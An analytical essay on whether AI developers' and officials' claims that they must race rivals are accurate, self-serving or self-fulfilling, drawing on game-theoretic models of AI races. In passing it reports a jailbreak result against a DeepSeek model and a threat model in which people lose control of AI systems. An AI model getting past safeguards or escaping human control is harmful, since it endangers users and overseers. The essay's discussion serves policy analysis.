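# Claims by AI developers and officials that they must race: how to test whether they are accurate, self-serving or self-fulfilling

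## What race claims say and the premises they depend on

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their executives, and the officials who might regulate them, often justify moving fast by saying that a rival will not stop. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made this argument about both companies and countries. If one company does not build powerful AI, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian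 countries "would simply keep going".

A race claim is a statement that the speaker must develop AI fast because a rival will not slow down. It combines a demand with a prediction about the rival's conduct, and the prediction is the part that outsiders can check. Many statements about an AI race are not race claims in this sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes the reward for winning but does not predict what a rival will do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that one peril of regulating AI was that China or somebody else might make faster progress, but a person can accept that warning and still want regulation.

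Americans have worried about losing to China in AI since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For some years it was unclear whether the supposed race was more than ordinary economic competition. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the stronger claim to 2024, when two widely read essays argued that the winner could determine the world's political future. Both were about something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). In 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

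### Three readings of one sentence

A race claim can be a report of the speaker's real incentives, a justification for a choice the speaker made on other grounds, or a self-fulfilling belief that brings about the racing it describes. The same claim can be all three, though people who argue about race claims tend to settle on one and treat it as a refutation of the others.

Suppose the head of company A tells a committee of legislators in January that company B is about to train a giant model, so a rule requiring six months of safety testing would give B the lead. B has no such plan. It sells customer-service software and hasn't budgeted for a large training run that year. A had set a spring release date months earlier to please investors, and the testing rule would make it miss that date. B's directors read the testimony, conclude that A is planning something big and that nobody will stop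 it, and order the chips. By the following January, B is training a giant model. A's claim was false and self-serving when A made it, but it led B to do what A had said B would do.

Each reading of the claim needs different evidence. B's January budget can help show whether the claim was accurate, A's plans from before the hearing whether it was a justification, and the reasons B's directors gave for buying the chips whether it was self-fulfilling. Proof that A profited from the claim would not show what was in B's budget. The date of the check also matters, because someone who checks the claim only in the second January will find it true and may credit A with foresight.

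A self-serving claim can also be sincere, and A's chief may have believed every word. Transformer grants that some people who warn of a race with China are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) use all three readings in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that the race metaphor misdescribes the competition, that it offers "a convenient alibi" to companies that neglect safety, and that policymakers who treat AI as a race may create one.

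### The six premises

"We must go fast because they will not stop" sounds like one thought. It takes at least six, which run as follows in the speaker's voice:

1. A named rival is heading for the same goal.
2. It will go on whatever we do.
3. Arriving first brings a large and lasting gain.
4. Our speed changes who arrives first.
5. No agreement to slow down is available.
6. The gain outweighs the risk that hurrying adds.

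Mateusz similarly divides the American case into four theses: that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world, that it would be good if the United States held that power, that the United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to build it remains the country's best option even after rivals react. Debate usually focuses on the last thesis and treats the others as background.

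Speakers often support the premise about a rival's goal with evidence about the rival's ability, but a country can have excellent engineers and a national AI plan and still pursue a different goal. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI for a decisive advantage over the United States. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

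Even if a rival is pursuing the same goal, it may be doing so because we are, in which case the premise that it will do so "whatever we do" is false. Nobody can directly observe how the rival would act if we acted differently, and its public statements are weaker evidence of this than they seem. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected calls from American AI executives to slow down at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026, saying "Development is paramount". That is fair evidence that Chinese advisers will not recommend slowing down at the request of American executives, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington offered to stop as well, under inspection.

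For the same reason, "they will not stop" and "they will not agree to stop" need separate support. A rival that would exploit a one-sided pause might still accept a mutual one that it could verify. Reuters reported that Johnson ruled out a moratorium and an international regulator, but said in the same session that he was sure Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another". Amodei argues that no agreement is available because AI has economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. Better means of verification would weaken that argument, so it may not hold indefinitely.

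For a race claim to hold, the gain from arriving first must be large and lasting. The strongest version of this premise is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly. That is a very high bar. Mateusz observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will in any of the three countries.

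Arbel and Tokson dispute the word "lasting". They argue that AI knowledge leaks through published papers, staff who change employers, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. It said little about the method, but the release proved that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage lies in factories and know-how that outsiders cannot easily copy.

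The significance of this example depends on what a four-month lead is worth. If developers are competing for market share, a rival that catches up that quickly takes much of the benefit away. But if an AI system can improve its own successors, and each improvement speeds up the next, four months might be enough for the leader to get so far ahead that no rival can catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because research usually has diminishing returns and chips and electricity would still be scarce. They may be right, but that depends on how fast self-improvement goes, which can't be determined from the example of o1 and R1.

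The premise that our speed changes who arrives first gets the least attention of the six, and it can be false for two opposite reasons. The leader may be so far ahead that it could pause and still arrive first. Or the follower may depend on the leader's work, so that when the leader speeds up, the follower does too. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a rival advances partly in this way, each stronger American model gives it better material to copy. The company version of the race claim also has a gap. If "others will do so nearly as fast", one company's stopping would not prevent powerful AI, but it does not follow that the company should hurry.

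The remaining premise is that the gains from racing outweigh the risks. When Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", in a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend. Hegseth's statement makes the premise explicit but doesn't argue for it. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of racing: the racer may lose, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the systems they build.

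The first five premises don't have to be certain, because even a modest chance that a hostile state will come to dominate the world could be reason enough to act. But the argument then depends entirely on the sixth premise, where the chance of losing control of AI must be weighed by the same standard.

### Which race?

"The goal" in the first premise can mean several things, and speakers slide between them.

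Companies race each other for customers, staff and investment, while states race each other for power. The US government can bind all American companies at once, so the premise that no agreement is available is hard to sustain for a race between them. Amodei thinks a common legal framework can handle the race between companies inside the democracies, but he sees no way to persuade the autocracies to stop. A company that responds to a proposed domestic rule by citing China has switched from the race between companies to the race between states. It then needs to give some evidence that the rule would change the outcome of the race between states.

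Speakers also define winning differently. For some, it means reaching AGI first. For David Sacks, who served as White House AI czar, the goal is commercial, and winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", Transformer reports, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Alexandr Wang, as head of the data company Scale AI, described a military race when he told a House subcommittee that the winner will be whichever country is quickest and most effective at integrating new technology "into war-fighting".

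Different kinds of race call for different policies, and sometimes for opposite ones, as with computer chips. People who think the first country to AGI takes everything will want to keep advanced chips away from China, while those who think the most widely used technology wins will want to sell them there. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Evidence for one race also isn't necessarily evidence for another. A Chinese drive to put AI into every factory is good evidence of a race for adoption but no evidence of a race to superintelligence. A rule that made American companies test their largest models for longer would hardly affect the race for adoption.

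### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

The most developed race claim of 2024 appeared in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China, and that a long lead is also the best hope for safety. Aschenbrenner argues for some of the six premises and assumes others.

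| Premise | Treatment | What he offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. China is heading for superintelligence | Mostly assumes | Evidence that China could compete, and a forecast that its leaders will "wake up" |
| 2. It will go on whatever America does | Assumes | No account of how American restraint would affect Chinese plans |
| 3. First place brings a large, lasting gain | Argues | The Gulf War comparison and the speed of automated research |
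| 4. American speed decides who is first | Argues in part | A case that theft could erase the lead |
| 5. No agreement is available | Argues | The temptation to cheat when months count |
| 6. The gain outweighs the added risk | Argues in part | A long lead buys time for safety work, if the leader uses it |

His case for a large gain starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. Superintelligence, he argues, would amount to billions of automated scientists and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively, by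 locating submarines and infiltrating launch sites with tiny drones. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the opposite view, that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, but there is no evidence against which to test either forecast.

The essay makes a strong case that China has the capacity to compete. Aschenbrenner notes that Chinese factories could already make chips on the process used for Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for equal performance, and that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. On intent, he writes that Americans should "operate under the assumption" of "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He mentions that Beijing might instead see AI as a threat to its rule and stifle it, but says only that he wouldn't count on it.

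He says yearly leaps in capability, ten-trillion-dollar valuations and trillion-dollar computing clusters would rouse China's leaders. Since he also thinks American companies have bet far more on AI than Chinese ones, most of these developments would be American. So by his own account, an American crash program would be a likely trigger for a Chinese one. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that China will go on whatever America does, and this conflict is the weakest point in the argument.

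His case against a treaty is better. He says arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, he argues, a few months' lead might be decisive, so both sides would be tempted to run a secret crash program. His premise is that no agreement is available yet, but he does want one later. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he thinks it should offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. But he also expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first while one side is pulling ahead, and he proposes no agreement for that period.

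He links the lead to safety by suggesting that a country might need to pause for six months during the most dangerous phase to make sure it can control its systems. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind, so it will not pause. He says a country with a large enough lead can "cash in" parts of it this way.

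The arithmetic is right, but speeding up lengthens a lead only if the rival does not speed up as much in response. If the rival speeds up equally, the lead stays the same and both arrive sooner, with less safety work done. Aschenbrenner also puts great weight on keeping a lead by stopping China from stealing American algorithms and models, which does not require faster training. He says a lead of only months might be decisive. A leader who believed this and could not measure the rival's progress precisely would have good reason to keep every month of that lead.

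The accurate, self-serving and self-fulfilling readings all fit this essay. Parts of it seriously try to report the facts. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. His financial interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, but it is not evidence that any of them is false. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, calls his narrative "performative", arguing that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

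### The safety-minded version

Amodei proposed a related plan four months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under what he called an entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991". He called the strategy a guess and said that a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND laid out roughly the same one.

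The essay gives a reason for wanting democracies ahead, that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", but says little about whether autocracies are racing or would stop. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct", and in the same answer insisted on protection against the dangers of America's own systems. In his 2026 essay, he tries to reconcile the two by arguing that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. This buffer resembles Aschenbrenner's lead, with the useful difference that part of it comes from slowing the rival down. By September 2026, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down while still asking Washington to keep chips from China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s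 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente is against American security interests, whatever one's ethics. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. Amodei and Tegmark differ over the sixth premise. If nobody can control AGI, it hardly matters who builds it first, and a buffer helps only if a few years of care would be enough to solve the control problem.

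Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, sets out the company's position as two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does none of this, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. The paper argues that a near tie would be bad for safety because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It rejects the idea of a finish line, so it relies on a milder form of the third premise, in which the leader has to keep renewing its advantage.

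Anthropic's paper supports the fourth premise with an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. If that is right, who is ahead depends more on access to chips than on the pace of American laboratories. None of the paper's three main recommendations is that those laboratories should train faster, so its argument is only partly a race claim. For the first premise, the paper cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. That spending shows a wish to lead in AI broadly, but it does not establish whether China wants superintelligence.

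The paper has real evidence for its worries about safety in China. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. This is a reason not to want a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that American companies would use an American lead to be careful, which the safety-minded version of the race claim depends on. In the paper's good scenario, the American lead "is growing" in 2028. If the United States were using its lead to be careful, we would expect the lead to shrink, unless chip controls were slowing China even more. The paper says democracies would have "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI in this scenario, but it doesn't estimate how much of the lead they would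 give up for safety.

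## Testing whether speed is the best reply to a fast rival

Everyone could be building AI as fast as possible without benefiting from it, yet people who make race claims often treat the race itself as evidence that speed is worthwhile. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes champions playing fierce chess at an event where every prize is for checkers. They really are playing chess, but it does them no good. The title comes from another image, of cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. A citizen who hears that a neighbouring city has hauled in a horse still doesn't know whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

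Grace cares about this because people use "they are racing" to support two serious conclusions: that a developer is justified in imposing large risks on everyone else, and that asking rivals to slow down is pointless because their incentives already determine what they will do. Both conclusions depend on the incentives being those of a race, and behaviour is weak evidence of that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their position in the race influenced their choices. People may well cut corners when they see a rival ahead, whether or not doing so serves their interests.

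### Two games that look the same from outside

A best reply is the choice that serves an actor best, given what it expects the others to do. Two tables show why a rival's speed alone is not enough to identify the kind of contest. Each cell lists the actor's payoff first and the rival's second.

In an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, going slowly pays best if the rival is likely enough to go slowly too:

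| Assurance game | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Actor slow | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Actor fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival goes slowly, the actor gets 4 by going slowly and 3 by going fast, so slow is the best reply. If the rival goes fast, the actor gets 0 by going slowly and 2 by going fast, so fast is the best reply. The outcomes where both go slowly and where both go fast are stable, since neither side gains by switching alone.

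Now raise the 3 to a 5 and leave everything else as it was:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Actor slow | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Actor fast | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does better by going fast, whether its rival is slow (5 rather than 4) or fast (2 rather than 0). Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both went slow.

Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so proof that China or OpenAI is racing doesn't show which game they are in. Only the payoff for racing alone distinguishes the two. The sixth premise of a race claim is that the gain outweighs the added risk, and a speaker who claims to be in a prisoner's dilemma has to defend this even for the case where the rival has reliably stopped. That is awkward to say in public. "We would love to slow down, but they won't" describes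 an assurance game, and the natural response is to look for ways to make each side confident that the other will slow down too.

If the rival goes slowly with probability p, going slowly in the assurance game brings 4p on average and going fast brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is called the threshold belief. An actor does better by going slowly only if it believes p is above this threshold, so talk that pushes its estimate below 2/3 can start a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast brings 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at every possible value of p, so going fast is better however much the actor trusts its rival.

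Neither table shows the case in which going slowly is the best reply whatever the rival does. This would happen if the payoff for going slowly against a fast rival were 3 instead of 0. Debates about AI races tend to skip this case, perhaps because it sounds like surrender, but some of the models below produce it.

### How competition wears safety down

Most later modelling starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

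A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also faces more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

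If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp more on safety than strong ones. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader bases its safety level, s, on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the runner-up gains from overtaking only if the leader's safety level is higher than that.

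| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster when μ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |

The formulas all follow from the assumptions. For larger μ, the risk is zero when teams know nothing and shrinks toward zero in the other two cases, because skill decides the race and recklessness does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

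With μ = 1, the results look like this:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is highly skilled and so has no need to gamble. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

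Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's strength. Two moderately hostile teams in that position take full precautions, but once each learns its own strength, the risk rises to 56 percent. Whether it then helps to learn the rival's strength depends on the level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues write that at full enmity, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge, but their formulas show a difference only when μ is above 1.

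This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two fully hostile and ignorant teams with μ = 1 each have an expected payoff of 0.25. If both kept to full safety, each would get 0.5, but either could then gain by cutting safety slightly. This result follows from two assumptions, that no team can decline to build and that a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat. A fully hostile team that is about to lose therefore has no reason to avoid a disaster. If human extinction is worse than losing the race, the model overstates the temptation to cut safety.

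Later papers have revised parts of it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, and harder if they discover they are close. So information isn't always dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

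### When would a state race alone?

The payoff for racing against a restrained rival separates the two games, and several recent papers are really arguments about that one cell.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

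Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and lowers it by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, which has the structure of the assurance game above. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, which makes the gain 2.4. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country. With c = 1, accelerating alone is worth 7.4, so restraint collapses. With c = 3, it is worth 5.4, so restraint can hold.

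Despite the paper's title, the prisoner's dilemma is one of two possible results. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c for the United States and China, so their paper doesn't prove that the two countries are trapped in that dilemma.

Their repeated version deserves more attention than it gets. Here AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and until it does, countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. A mutual baseline pace is stable if

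(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r,

where r is the interim return from the baseline pace minus the return from accelerating alone. Put p at 0.9 and keep c at 3. The left side is about −0.07, so restraint survives as long as accelerating alone earns no more than 0.07 extra per round. That's a thin margin. If faster development also sells more subscriptions and attracts more investors, r could easily fall below it, and the players would race for this year's revenue even though none of them would race for AGI itself. This seems to me to fit companies much better than it fits states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND model, adds risks that accumulate over time, which could again make cooperation possible.

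Grace had criticized the arms-race picture earlier, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her version of an arms race, a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. She then adds a probability d that building by either side destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10. Building alone is now worth 9 − 20d, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10d and abstaining is worth −10.

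With d below 45 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 percent, each side wants to copy the other. Above 90 percent, it is best not to build even if the rival does, and Grace calls the extreme case a suicide race. She says the parameters are made up. An arms race arises only under some parameter values, and nobody has shown that those values describe AI.

Her 2023 article in Time made the same point without numbers: one side can win an ordinary arms race, but here the winner may be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because another might. The argument holds only if the disaster would hit everyone and is reasonably likely. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved can accept her reasoning and still conclude that AI is an arms race.

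*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, reduces the dispute to one fraction. Suppose winning safely is worth W, disaster is worth −D, and nobody building is worth 0. If the probability of disaster is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because building alone is worse than nobody building. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

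The fraction doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. A speaker who describes how terrible a Chinese victory would be has given a reason to match China's speed if China is moving fast, but not a reason to race if China has stopped.

One reader of the essay objected that the value of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a disaster if the winner gets to shape the whole future. The same reader added that superintelligence could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. I don't think the essay fully answers this. Its author replies that government officials don't take life extension into account but allows that heads of laboratories might well do so, and heads of laboratories are among the people claiming that they must race.

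### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the racers' own assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. A rival with nuclear weapons would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. To be decisive, it would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. And if control held, a handful of people would have the means to overthrow their own government.

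From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their sample payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for abstaining alone. (The paper prints the last two in reverse, contradicting its own text.) With these numbers, abstaining is the better choice even if a state thinks its rival is unlikely to abstain, as long as it puts that probability, p, above 1/9, where 10p exceeds 2p + (1 − p). Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

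But in another example from the same paper, the United States chooses to build. It is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China's building fell below 10 percent, so the United States would need to be more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back too. Raising the required confidence from 11 to 90 percent turns an easy treaty into a very hard one, and the difference comes entirely from the numbers assumed in the two examples.

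The paper's argument depends mostly on the assumption that states put survival first. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing from winning a race against a rival who has stopped, so even a small danger is enough to deter it from racing. A government that also wants supremacy, or a company that wants profits, would value that outcome differently. The argument is strongest against people who say they want to race purely in self-defence, which is the reason most official race claims give.

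### Replying to a rival who will not slow down

The harder case is a rival that really is going fast and will continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives perhaps the bleakest answer. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps everyone alive. The smallest prize that would justify a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, I is the upfront cost and D is the damage if the strike fails. Greater potential damage therefore makes a player more cautious. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so D drops out and the player deploys at the same point however terrible the disaster would be.

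The algebra restates the race claim. If the rival will build a system as dangerous as ours whatever we do, our caution is useless. The claim therefore depends on whether one side's caution lowers the risk when the other side has none.

In the RAND model, the first country to accelerate triggers the full shared cost c, and a second adds nothing to it, so accelerating is always the best reply to a fast rival. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations, and it is a big one. In the example above with c = 3, a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival gets 0.6. If the second country's acceleration raised the shared cost from 3 to anything above 5.4, accelerating would bring less than 0.6, and the best reply would be to keep to the baseline.

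Grace's 2022 essay reaches the same answer by considering safety research that rivals can use. In one of her spreadsheet models, the opponent puts everything into capabilities. Unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. Full investment in safety cuts a player's own chance of being first from 50 percent to zero. Even so, the player's best move is to invest everything in safety, because half of that work carries over to the opponent and makes its likely victory much safer. Nobody knows whether half would carry over in reality, and a rival in a hurry might ignore the research. Grace says the models probably aren't very good.

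*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. In a disaster, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice. It is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, so the safety level s for racing is 0.85.

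A state does best to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1,

and to pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. For two evenly matched states, where L is one half, the formulas give these thresholds:

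| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each does best to pause whatever the other does. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

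When one state is ahead, the two states' best replies can differ. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's best reply is then to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard's best reply is to race. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The result counts against officials' claim that America is well ahead and must therefore hurry, but it also counts against hopes for a stable treaty.

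Much of this result depends on the model's generous assumption that a state that pauses can still win, and that the danger disappears if it does. In the top row of the table, a paused state beats a racing rival about 18 percent of the time. That describes a slow and careful developer better than a country that has stopped under a moratorium. If a paused state cannot win, the model no longer gives it a reason to pause against a racing rival. The argument for a mutual pause is much less affected, since it requires only that disaster be bad enough.

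The paper also argues that states are coming to expect more harm from a disaster. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any head of government thinks a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad as supremacy would be good.

### What an assessor has to estimate

Whether speed is the best reply depends most on how much the actor's own speed adds to the probability of disaster. People usually estimate the total probability instead. In Grace's survey of more than 550 researchers, for example, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 10 percent or more. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that growth in risk restrains a race, while a severe but constant risk cannot stop it. Firms that already face great danger have little left to protect, so added risk seems unimportant to them. An official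 who says "the risk is there anyway" is claiming that another fast developer would add nothing to it, and ought to explain why.

Assessors can also compare speakers' support for racing with their own estimates of the risk. According to the 2026 essay on the prisoner's dilemma, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. Under the essay's assumptions, someone who puts it at 10 percent and would still race a rival who had stopped must think disaster is less than nine times as bad as winning is good. Speakers may believe this, but they should have to state that judgment openly.

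The next quantities to estimate are the value of being first and how much speed changes the odds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates the two for a state that is considering breaking an agreement. Set the value of cooperation at 1, and count both losing and disaster as 0. If winning is worth 2 and other states detect cheating at once, the cheating state has about an even chance of winning, so the expected value of cheating can't exceed the 1 it would get from cooperating. If it can build a secret lead that raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent, the expected value of cheating rises to 1.62.

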